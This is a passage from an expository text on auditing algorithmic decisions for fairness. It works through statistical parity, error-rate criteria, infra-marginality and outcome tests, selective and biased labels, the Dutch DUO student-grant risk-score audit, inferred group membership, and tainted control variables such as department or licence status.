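The table covers only the lender's side. Under a single threshold for everyone, the most profitable of these four rules, black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Parity overcorrected, making it easier for them to qualify than for others. Hardt and colleagues could see both effects only because they had the outcomes.

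### Why parity needs separate thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain where such losses come from in their study of pre-trial detention. A decision of 1 here means detention, and Y is 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released. The defendant's risk, p(X), is the probability of this given everything the court can see. A constant c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. The value of a decision rule d is

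E[d(X) × (p(X) − c)]

Each detention adds p(X) − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that fairness constraints change the best rule as follows:

- Under statistical parity, it has a separate risk threshold for each group.
- Under equal false positive rates, it also has a threshold for each group, usually at different levels from those for parity.
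- Under conditional statistical parity, it has a threshold for each combination of group and stratum, such as white defendants with no prior convictions.

To prove the result for statistical parity, suppose the court must detain 30% of each group. It prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each, so each group's threshold is the risk of the least risky person detained. If risk is distributed differently in each group, the thresholds will almost always differ. The court still has to choose the percentage. Each further detainee is less risky than the one before, but detaining each one imposes the same burden, so a single percentage is best. Repeating the argument within each stratum proves the result for conditional statistical parity.

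Equal false positive rates need a different argument. Within a group, a rule without a threshold detains some people while releasing others with a higher risk. Suppose the court releases 10 detainees with a risk of 10%, of whom 9 would have committed no violent crime. It can then detain 15 people with a risk of 40%, of whom 9 would also have committed none, and the false positive rate stays the same. The court now detains five more people and prevents five more crimes, which is a gain because c is less than 1. A swap like this can improve any rule without a threshold, so the best rule must have one.

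The theorem assumes that risk varies smoothly, without many people at exactly the same level. If many people are exactly at the threshold, the court may need to choose among them by lottery.

The delivery company shows what separate thresholds mean for individuals. Suppose its software estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well, estimates correctly, and selects everyone with a chance of at least 50%:

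| Chance of doing the job well | Men | Women | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 160 | 60 | Selected |
| 60% | 100 | 100 | Selected |
| 20% | 240 | 340 | Rejected |

This again gives 260 men and 160 women, of whom the company can expect 318 to do well. If it had to select 210 of each sex, it would do best to drop 50 men with a 60% chance of doing well and add 50 women with a 20% chance. It could then expect about 20 fewer good workers. It would also reject men who were three times as likely to do well as some of the women it accepted, which is hard to defend to those men if the estimates are right.

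### The Broward County estimates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured these drawbacks using records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained a new risk model on all the recorded information except race. Each rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had classed as medium or high risk. For conditional statistical parity, they counted only the number of prior convictions as a legitimate factor, grouped into four bins: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more.

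| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who were low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

Each row is a comparison with a single threshold for everyone, and "low risk" describes people who would have been released under that threshold. The increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent crimes for every 100 under the single threshold.

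These estimates, published in 2017, were calculated from past records, and no court put the rules into practice. The 4% figure also depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate. If the court had accepted every variable in the model as legitimate, conditional statistical parity would have imposed no constraint and the figure would have been zero.

The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. The overall release rates were 60% and 82%, a ratio of 73%, which is below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. An auditor with only the decisions would therefore have flagged a rule that held everyone to the same standard. Whether it really was the same standard depends on how well arrests reflect crimes, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues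 question.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) calculate that if 25% were the right risk threshold for everybody in Broward County, parity would require 16% for one race and 31% for the other. They assign the 16% threshold to black defendants, but this must be a slip. Black defendants had higher estimated risks, so a lower threshold for them would widen the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel also conclude that parity would be too strict on white defendants, which implies that white defendants would have the lower threshold.

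Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that parity could harm both groups. To achieve it, a court would detain white defendants who posed little danger and release black defendants who posed more. Since most violent criminals know their victims, much of the resulting harm would fall on black communities. American law is also an obstacle. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect thresholds that differ by race to face "strict scrutiny", the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

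### One standard, different rates

In the delivery company's table, men and women face the same 50% threshold, yet all the usual rates differ:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 81% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 14% |
| Share of selected people who do the job well | 78% | 71% |

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the point where somebody only just qualifies, and a double standard would set that point differently for women. None of the four rates measures the margin, because they are averages that include people far from it, such as the 160 men with a 90% chance, whom the company would have selected under almost any standard.

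A single threshold can select men and women at different rates even when their base rates are equal. Suppose half the men have a 70% chance of doing the job well and the other half have a 30% chance, while a quarter of the women have an 80% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. Half of each sex would do well, but a 50% threshold selects half the men and only a quarter of the women.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give a medical example in the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The example is useful because doctor and patient want the same thing. Doctors can offer a blood test for diabetes to anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, the level at which the benefit of early treatment outweighs the trouble of the test. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, this would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive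 rates of 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and doctors would test some white patients who were better off without it.

They also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no optimal rule satisfies statistical parity or equal false positive rates. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change in the distributions can eliminate them. The theorem concerns exact equality, though, so it matters less to an auditor who allows some tolerance. The two screening rates, for example, have a ratio of 85%, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

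Infra-marginality is an equally strong objection to the criteria that auditors would use once they had outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a hypothetical change in policing to show how a false positive rate can mislead. Suppose that 100 black defendants would commit no violent crime if released, and that a court detains 30 of them. Prosecutors then start to pursue minor drug offences and bring in 50 more such defendants, all of whom the court releases. The false positive rate drops from 30% to 20%, although the court treats the first 100 the same as before and 50 more people have been arrested.

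People who want to wait for outcomes disagree about how to use them. Hardt and colleagues want to compare error rates, partly because of the incentives this creates. A lender that must equalise error rates loses money when its predictions are poor for one group, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal false positive rates often have nothing to do with poor data. In Broward County, their risk scores ranked black defendants about as accurately as white ones. When they deliberately made the scores for black defendants less informative, the false positive rate for black defendants fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance.

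In one setting, equalised odds comes out worse than statistical parity. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider a college that has a limited number of places and wants both a well-prepared class and more students from an under-represented group. They prove that if the college adopts a version of equalised odds, some other policy would almost always do better on both aims. Statistical parity does not always have this defect. With two groups, the college has two thresholds to set, and the number of places and the parity requirement can determine both. Equalised odds adds a further requirement, which those two thresholds usually cannot also meet.

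### Adding outcomes to a gap in decisions

An auditor interested in the margin can also compare the outcomes of selected people across groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed this "outcome test" in 1957. If the women a company hired perform better than the men it hired, the company may have held the women to a higher hiring standard. The test needs outcomes only for the people selected, so selective labels are enough.

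The outcome test is also vulnerable to infra-marginality. In the delivery company example, the women selected do slightly worse than the men, although both faced the same threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give a starker example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying drugs or weapons, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Police who search everyone with a chance of at least 10% will find something in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The lower success rate makes it look as if police search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same threshold to both groups.

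Combining decision rates with outcomes helps, though not always. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and 39% and 44% of those searches succeed. Both comparisons suggest that police set a lower bar for searching red drivers. These figures could arise if police search red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be guilty and blue drivers who are at least 35% likely. They could also arise from thresholds of 30% and 25%, which set the lower bar for blue drivers, if guilty drivers are easier to tell from innocent ones in the blue group.

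Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, identify a condition that rules out this second explanation. The share of women among applicants with a given chance of doing the job well must only rise or only fall as that chance increases. In the delivery company's table, the condition holds because the share falls from 59% to 50% to 27%. When the condition holds and the company selects women less often than men, but the women it selects do better than the men it selects, it must be holding women to a higher threshold.

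The proof is by contradiction and assumes that women's threshold is no higher than men's. The condition implies that one sex has better prospects both overall and among the people above any given threshold. If women have the better prospects, the company will select them at least as often as men. If men have the better prospects, the selected women will do no better than the selected men. Each case contradicts one of the two findings.

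Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

The gap in selection rates is thus the first half of a test that the auditor can finish once outcomes are known. At the delivery company, the first half suggests a possible double standard against women. Under the first invented set of labels, the selected women do worse than the selected men, so the second half does not support that suspicion. Under the second set, the two groups do about equally well, so the result is inconclusive.

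### Measuring a gap without requiring equal rates

The lost profits and extra crimes come from forcing a system to equalise its rates, not from measuring the rates. Hardt and colleagues draw this distinction for their own criteria and similar ones, which they recommend for "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". A violation gives someone who understands the field a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness.

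Corbett-Davies and Goel consider the usual measures ill-suited to both diagnosis and design, because a gap between groups reflects the distribution of risk more than the quality of the decisions. They are right that a gap cannot show whether the groups were held to different standards or differ in risk. But a gap can reveal discrimination that some outcome-based checks would miss, as an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows.

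Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and an official wants to release every white defendant. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risk scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' arrests and gives them all a score of 20%. Anyone who scores above 30%, black or white, is detained. The scores are calibrated, since defendants with a score of 20% reoffend equally often in both races. Yet the official detains the riskiest black defendants and no white ones. Comparing detention rates would expose the difference. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions. A gap in detention rates gives auditors grounds to ask for access.

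An investigation can also lead to remedies other than equal rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could gather better data, raise the threshold for detaining anyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. The delivery company could stop preferring licence holders for depot jobs, which would probably narrow the gap and might also improve its choice of depot staff.

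Waiting also has drawbacks. The mortgage bank, for instance, would keep turning people away for ten years before its auditor had the outcomes.

However, the difference between measuring and requiring can disappear in practice. If a regulator fines every company whose ratio is below 80%, managers will treat the ratio as a target, and the drawbacks of separate thresholds will return. New York City's law partly avoids this by setting no minimum ratio.

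## Whether recorded or estimated outcomes can be trusted

Suppose the delivery company waits a year, as critics of statistical parity advise, and records its recruits' performance in column Y. The auditor could then compare true positive rates instead of selection rates. Whether that is better depends on whose outcomes the company has recorded and what the records measure.

### Outcomes for only some people

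The company will have outcomes for the 420 people it selected and none for the 580 it rejected. Under the second invented set of labels, 200 of the selected men and 125 of the selected women do the job well. An auditor who uses only these records will find that 100% of the people of each sex who did well had been selected, so equal opportunity appears to hold perfectly. The actual true positive rates are 80% for men and 50% for women, because the company also rejected 50 men and 125 women who would have done well.

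*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero, however unfair the system is, because everyone in the records was accepted. Selective labels are still enough to check predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected.

Lenders have long had the same problem, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two of their responses. The "known good-bad" approach treats the accepted applicants as the whole population, which would repeat the auditor's mistake. "Reject inference" fills in the missing outcomes, for example by predicting them.

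The result then depends on the predictions. In the second set of labels, 21% of the rejected men and 37% of the rejected women would have done well. If the auditor's model predicts 21% for both groups, it will count 71 good workers among the rejected women instead of 125. Women's true positive rate will appear to be 64%, and the measured gap between men and women will be 16 points instead of 30.

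*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for this distortion:

apparent TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e / q)

Here r is the share of the group that the system rejected, e is the amount by which the model overestimates the share of good workers among them, and q is the group's base rate after the predictions are filled in. For women, r is 68%, e is −16 points and q is 39%, which turns 50% into 64%. The result depends more on predicted outcomes when the system rejects a larger share of the group.

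### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

A complete column Y can also mislead. In American health care, a commercial system helped to decide which of millions of patients should get extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the system used each patient's predicted health-care costs as a measure of need. As *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* explains, black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because of disparities in access and treatment. The system therefore recommended too few black patients for extra care. An auditor who treated high spending as the correct outcome could have found the predictions equally accurate for both groups and missed the problem.

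Labels can also be somebody's opinion. Suppose an assessor judges all 1,000 of the delivery company's applicants, but overlooks some of the 250 women who would do the job well. The effect on equal opportunity depends on which women the assessor overlooks:

| Labels for women | Recorded as qualified | Of these, selected | Apparent true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 125 | 50% |
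| 50 overlooked at random | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 94 overlooked, all of them rejected by the software | 156 | 125 | 80% |

Random oversights leave the true positive rate unchanged, though they raise women's apparent false positive rate from 14% to 20%. The problem is serious in the last row, where the assessor and the software undervalue the same women. Women's apparent true positive rate then matches the 80% for men, so equal opportunity appears to hold.

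That worry is realistic because developers often train a system on the same kind of human decisions that an auditor later uses to check it. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, warn that equalised odds may not detect bias a model has inherited from such decisions. Even work intended to correct biased labels faces this problem. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) adjusts its training data to meet a fairness constraint, but when the constraint is equal opportunity, it measures violations with the observed labels because the true ones are unavailable.

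Yu and colleagues propose comparing two sets of decisions without assuming that either is correct. Suppose a panel reads the same 1,000 applications as the software and selects 45% of the men and 40% of the women. If the software's selection rate is 7 points higher than the panel's for men and 8 points lower for women, it favours men by 15 points relative to the panel. When two recruiters have judged different applicants, both can be compared with a model trained on one recruiter's decisions. In their tests, fewer than 10% of comparisons gave a false alarm and fewer than 10% missed a real difference.

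Comparing the software with the panel requires no outcome labels, but it can't show which of the two is fairer. If the panel shares the software's biases, the comparison won't reveal them.

### The Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while really living with their parents. According to the minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the system followed fixed rules and involved no artificial intelligence. Holstege and colleagues reproduce the rules:

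score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education. A student under 19 who lived in the same postcode as their parents got 120 points, while one aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 kilometres away got 5. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students, depending on their age when they registered at a separate address.

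A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from their parents and had no adjustment would score 78 in the lowest levels of vocational education and 52 at university, so only the vocational student would be classed as high risk.

DUO's staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. In 2023, journalists published accounts from lawyers who had defended 376 students against DUO. According to a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, 367 of these students had a migration background. This share was alarming, but the lawyers' clients weren't a random sample of the students DUO had checked.

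Officials had reviewed only 3,179 students to find out whether DUO's suspicions were right, and there were two reasons to distrust the resulting labels. First, DUO's own process had chosen these students. Suppose 10% of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and inspectors check 620 of 10,000 students in one group and 100 of 10,000 in the other. They will record 62 cases of misuse in the first group and 10 in the second, although misuse is equally common in both.

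The second reason is that inspectors made mistakes. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, students won one in four of the court cases. Students with strong cases were probably more likely to go to court, so the error rate across all investigations may have been lower.

Holstege and colleagues therefore applied statistical parity to the risk classifications, which were available for a population of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. In European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. They also chose statistical parity because the rate of high-risk classifications bears directly on that disadvantage. Separately, they chose not to adjust for the three characteristics in the score.

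### Looking for groups without group labels

Column A was missing too, because DUO did not know which students had a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues wanted to see whether a clustering method could find the affected students without this information. For the 2014 data, they gave each student a 1 for high risk or a 0 otherwise, and proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the students for a later test, and put the rest in a single cluster.
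2. Choose the cluster in which the 1s and 0s vary most. For yes-or-no values, this is the one whose high-risk rate is closest to 50%.
3. Split it in two with k-modes, a standard method that puts people together when they match on as many characteristics as possible. The characteristics here were education, age band and distance band.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough. The auditors tried minimum sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and kept the one that gave the best-separated clusters.
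5. Repeat from step 2 until no further split is possible.
6. Assign each student set aside in step 1 to the cluster they most resemble, and test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's.

To keep a split, the published procedure also requires at least one half to have a high-risk rate no lower than the original cluster's. Every split meets this condition, because the cluster's rate is a weighted average of the two halves' rates and they can't both be below it.

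The method searches for clusters that differ, so it will find some by chance even in a fair system. Step 6 therefore tests the clusters on held-out data, because testing them on the same students would confirm differences that weren't real. The auditors also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are several.

For 2014, they left out 34,050 students with an unknown risk, often because the distance was missing. The other 214,599 fell into three clusters:

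| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

Among the 42,920 students held out for the test, 49% of those in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. The differences for all three clusters were statistically significant. There were two clusters in the 2019 data, one with a high-risk rate of 17% and an estimated non-European share of 14%, and the other with a high-risk rate of 46% and an estimated non-European share of 36%.

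The estimates of migration background came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, not from the method itself. The office supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age band and distance band. Each combination belongs to only one cluster, so the auditors could average the shares within each cluster.

The clusters capture only part of the disparity. If background made no difference within a cluster, the table would imply that about 28% of students with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 18% of the rest, a ratio of 1.5. An earlier audit, also based on national statistics, found that the algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch descent, according to Ad Valvas, the news site of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

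The earlier audit could do this without data on any individual's background because the scoring system was unusually simple. Apart from the adjustment, students with the same education, age band and distance band all received the same score, so a table of shares for each combination was nearly as good as a full column A.

The earlier audit also examined how DUO's staff used the scores. They selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times more often than other students. Among students the algorithm had classed as low risk, they still did so 1.8 times more often, so the algorithm can't have been the only cause. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that before these statistics became available, investigators had to rely on surnames and assessments.

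Holstege and colleagues state that their tool can't establish prohibited discrimination by itself. They had only aggregate figures on migration background, so they had to estimate its share in each cluster and couldn't analyse precisely how background, cluster and risk classification were related.

The clusters were also almost bound to differ, because the auditors grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to score them. Anyone who read the rules could have guessed that vocational students living near their parents would stand out. The method would be more useful for a system whose rules were secret or too complicated to read. Even then, auditors would need outside information to connect a cluster with a protected group.

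### Apology and repayment

In March 2024, after an investigation by the consultancy PwC, the education minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination and apologised. The minister wrote in a letter that DUO and the ministry had designed the process without a sound basis and maintained it poorly. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority also found that the scoring broke European privacy law, and about 21,500 students were selected and checked between 2013 and 2022.

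The government later decided to repay everyone it had penalised. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports that this covers 10,000 students and should cost €61 million, made up of €47 million in repayments and €14 million in administration. Boomsma's parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), mentions a plan to pay fined students a further €2,000 in damages.

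Some of these students may have misused the grant, but the ministry considered the evidence unlawful in every case because of how DUO had selected students, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. The selection process had undermined the legal basis of the outcome labels as well as their statistical reliability.

### Inferring who belongs to which group

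Without a helpful statistics office, auditors often infer each person's group. BISG, the method that Meta used for its housing adverts, combines two probabilities:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of the country's black population and 0.01% of its white population. BISG gives a resident with that surname a 94% probability of being black. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong when relatives live near each other.

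Errors unrelated to the decision make a gap look smaller. If the delivery company's auditor guessed sex from first names and got 20% of each sex wrong at random, the selection rates would appear to be 48% for men and 36% for women, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct the apparent gap by dividing it by 0.6.

Real errors are often less convenient. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, inferred the race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had also reported it themselves. They used a version of BISG that includes first names and assigned each voter to the most likely group. It was right for 81% of voters overall, but it classed 32% of black voters as white. Xin and colleagues then compared the average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of each voter's age and sex in the same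 postal area:

| Group | Extra monthly premium, reported race | Expected from mixing the groups | Extra monthly premium, inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The extra premiums are relative to white voters' premiums. The gap for black voters grew by 29%, even though mixing some white voters into the other groups should have made every gap smaller. This is probably because the method and insurers both rely partly on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the main group in their area, so the voters it labels black live disproportionately in mostly black areas, and their premiums reflect those areas.

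An auditor can't always tell from inferred groups alone whether a ranking is fair. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves this with two imaginary rankings. In both, everyone in the top half is inferred to be in group 1 and everyone else in group 0. In the first ranking, a coin toss decides each person's true group, regardless of position, so the ranking is fair. In the second, the inferred labels are all correct, so every member of group 1 ranks above every member of group 0. The auditor sees the same data in both cases. The paper also shows that corrections are possible, but only under assumptions about how the errors in the inferred labels relate to the ranking.

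Using probabilities of group membership is usually better than making a firm guess about each person's group. An auditor can count someone with a 70% chance of being a woman as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. This works if the probabilities are accurate and, given the information used to calculate them, unrelated to the decision. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested the use of probabilities on racial gaps in high income in the Adult data. For the combination of gaps that its proxy could measure best, it estimated 3.4 points, give or take 1.7, compared with 2.8 using recorded race. This result is encouraging, but the margin of error is large even in the most favourable case.

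In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) estimate, without classifying individuals, the share of women among the people selected and among the people rejected. Statistical parity requires only these shares. At the delivery company, they are 38% of 420 and 59% of 580, which correspond to the 160 women selected and the 340 rejected. The method needs a separate set of people whose sex is known, but it allows for differences between those people and the applicants. In five sets of experiments, it beat earlier methods of measuring statistical parity. Some versions did well even though they were poor at guessing any individual's group, which helps protect privacy.

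Missing group data can also affect what an audit recommends. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that chose the best of several ways to make a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the choice in 37% of cases, while rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and a partly different sample changed it in 54%. Tomar concludes that auditors should publish this rerun baseline alongside their results. The simulations hid labels only while the models were being built or adjusted, and used the true groups to measure fairness, so they don't show that an auditor can do without group data.

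### Estimating outcomes from scores and a few labels

Many systems produce a probability for each person, and an auditor can use it in place of the missing outcome. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the formula for a group's true positive rate:

TPR = (sum of the probabilities of the people selected) / (sum of everyone's probabilities)

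The delivery company's software selected everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing the job well. The selected women's chances added up to 114, and all the women's chances added up to 182. Dividing 114 by 182 gives women's true positive rate, 63%, without using outcome labels.

This method is reliable only if the probabilities are right for each group. If the 340 rejected women really had a 40% chance of doing well instead of 20%, the second sum would be 250 and the true positive rate only 46%. An auditor who relies on the software's probabilities is assuming that its predictions for the people it rejected are correct, which is what an audit should question.

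A few real labels can check the probabilities, but estimating a fairness gap from labels alone can take many more. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) consider a minority that makes up 20% of the population, with a base rate of 20% in both groups and true positive rates of 95% and 90%. An auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled people to be 95% sure of estimating that 5-point gap to within one point.

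Ji and colleagues instead use the labels to correct the scores. They fit a curve for each group that converts the model's score into a more accurate probability, then apply it to everyone without a label. The curves for different groups share some information, which helps when one group has few labels. These are the average errors when they estimated gaps in true positive rates for a small neural network with 200 labels:

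| Data set | Groups | Labels alone | Labels and corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men and women | 16.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank (telemarketing) | Age groups | 16.8 points | 4.8 points |
| German (credit) | Men and women | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The method did worse on the German data, probably because the test set had only 334 people and the auditor already had labels for most of them. An error of 4 or 5 points is much better than 16, but still too large for an auditor who wants to detect a 5-point gap.

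Ji and colleagues noticed that their method became overconfident as the number of labels increased. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026, reports a simulation in which that method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The curve had the wrong shape, so adding labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong answer.

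The newer method, Infairness, predicts the missing outcomes with a more flexible model, which can also use information such as age or insurance type. The predictors include the system's score and decision, which ensures that errors from choosing the wrong form of model cancel out on average in a large sample. In a test on hospital records, Infairness estimated how well a system detected depression in white and non-white patients, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. It reduced the variance of the estimates by at least 43.5% compared with using the labels alone. With Infairness, about 490 labels would therefore have given estimates as precise as those from 872 labels alone. This matters because clinicians can take ten minutes to label one record.

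Infairness assumes that the labelled people are a random sample. The 3,179 Dutch students were not, and neither are a lender's customers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones, but this is impossible for applicants with a certain history if the lender never accepts any of them. The paper's algorithm therefore encourages a lender to vary whom it accepts. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm achieved about the same fairness as a system that could see every outcome.

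The most reliable remedy is to check or select some people at random. According to Cursor, DUO was to select students for checks at random after the scandal. This would also give a future auditor much better labels.

The delivery company could do something similar by hiring a random tenth of the people its software rejected, 24 men and 34 women. Under the second set of labels, about 5 of the men and 12 or 13 of the women would do well. The auditor could then estimate a true positive rate of roughly 69% to 95% for men and 41% to 64% for women. That would show that the software violated equal opportunity, provided that the new staff's ratings weren't biased in the same way as the software. The company would also have hired about 40 people who were bad at the job.

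## Which characteristics an audit may control for

If the delivery company never hires that random tenth, its auditor has two correct results that conflict. The software selects men at a rate 20 percentage points higher than women, but it selects men and women with the same licence status at equal rates. The auditor has to decide whether the difference in licences justifies the difference in selection, and can't do so from the table of 1,000 applicants alone.

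### Berkeley's departments

The best-known real dispute over which characteristics to control for concerns Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, in which men had the higher admission rate overall but not in most of the large departments. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) covers 12,763 applicants to 101 departments and programmes. The overall gap of 9 percentage points was much too large to be due to chance.

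Each department made its own decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of 85 departments, 4 were significantly biased against women and 6 against men. When they pooled the data, allowing for how hard each department was to enter, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

The reversal occurs because men and women tended to apply to different departments. About half the men who applied to the six largest departments chose A or B, which each admitted more than 60% of applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Everyone else applied to departments that admitted between 6% and 35%.

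The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which reproduces a textbook example, removes the effect of department choice by giving both sexes the same mix of departments. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's advantage comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without it, both averages are 33%.

Retellings often add that somebody sued Berkeley over the admissions figures. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion and concludes that there was no such case.

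Bickel and colleagues thought the admissions committees had mostly been fair. But they also thought women had been treated unfairly before they applied, because they had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields with less funding and worse job prospects.

Controlling for department can hide discrimination if the university influenced where women applied. A department might have put women off with its advertising, or had a reputation for treating them badly. The shortage of female applicants would then be a result of discrimination. The university could also have underfunded the programmes that attracted women, so that those programmes had fewer places. Every department could then treat its own applicants equally while women as a whole were admitted at a lower rate than men.

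Equal rates within a department can also be misleading, because the data include no measure of qualifications. If only exceptional women applied to a male-dominated department, they should have had a higher admission rate than the men. Department A's 82% admission rate for women might therefore reflect favouritism or be too low.

The statistician William Kruskal discussed a further problem with Bickel, that an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the decision. These invented figures for one department show what could go wrong:

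| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| State residents | 14 of 20 (70%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Other applicants | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All applicants | 46 of 100 (46%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

The department looks fair until the auditor controls for residence, after which women have the lower selection rate in both rows. An auditor can't tell from the data alone whether the list of controls is complete.

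### Tainted factors

Now suppose the delivery company's male and female applicants drive equally well. Of the 500 women, 400 deserve a licence, as do 400 of the men, but biased examiners refused licences to 250 of these women. That leaves 150 women with a licence, as in the original table.

The software still selects 60% of licence holders and 20% of everyone else, so conditional statistical parity holds. Without the examiners' bias, it would have selected 260 women for jobs instead of 160, but an auditor who compares only people with the same licence status will report no gap.

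Of the two kinds of parity, only statistical parity shows the gap. But it would show the same 20-point gap if the examiners had been fair and fewer women had wanted to drive. An auditor therefore needs information from outside the table to explain the gap.

Researchers who study pay call factors like this licence "tainted". The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) uses the term for a variable that discrimination may have influenced, and gives academic rank as an example. Suppose a university pays professors $80,000 and lecturers $60,000, regardless of sex, and 60% of the men but only 30% of the women are professors. Men then earn $6,000 more on average. Controlling for rank makes the whole difference disappear, even if it exists because the university discriminated by promoting men too readily.

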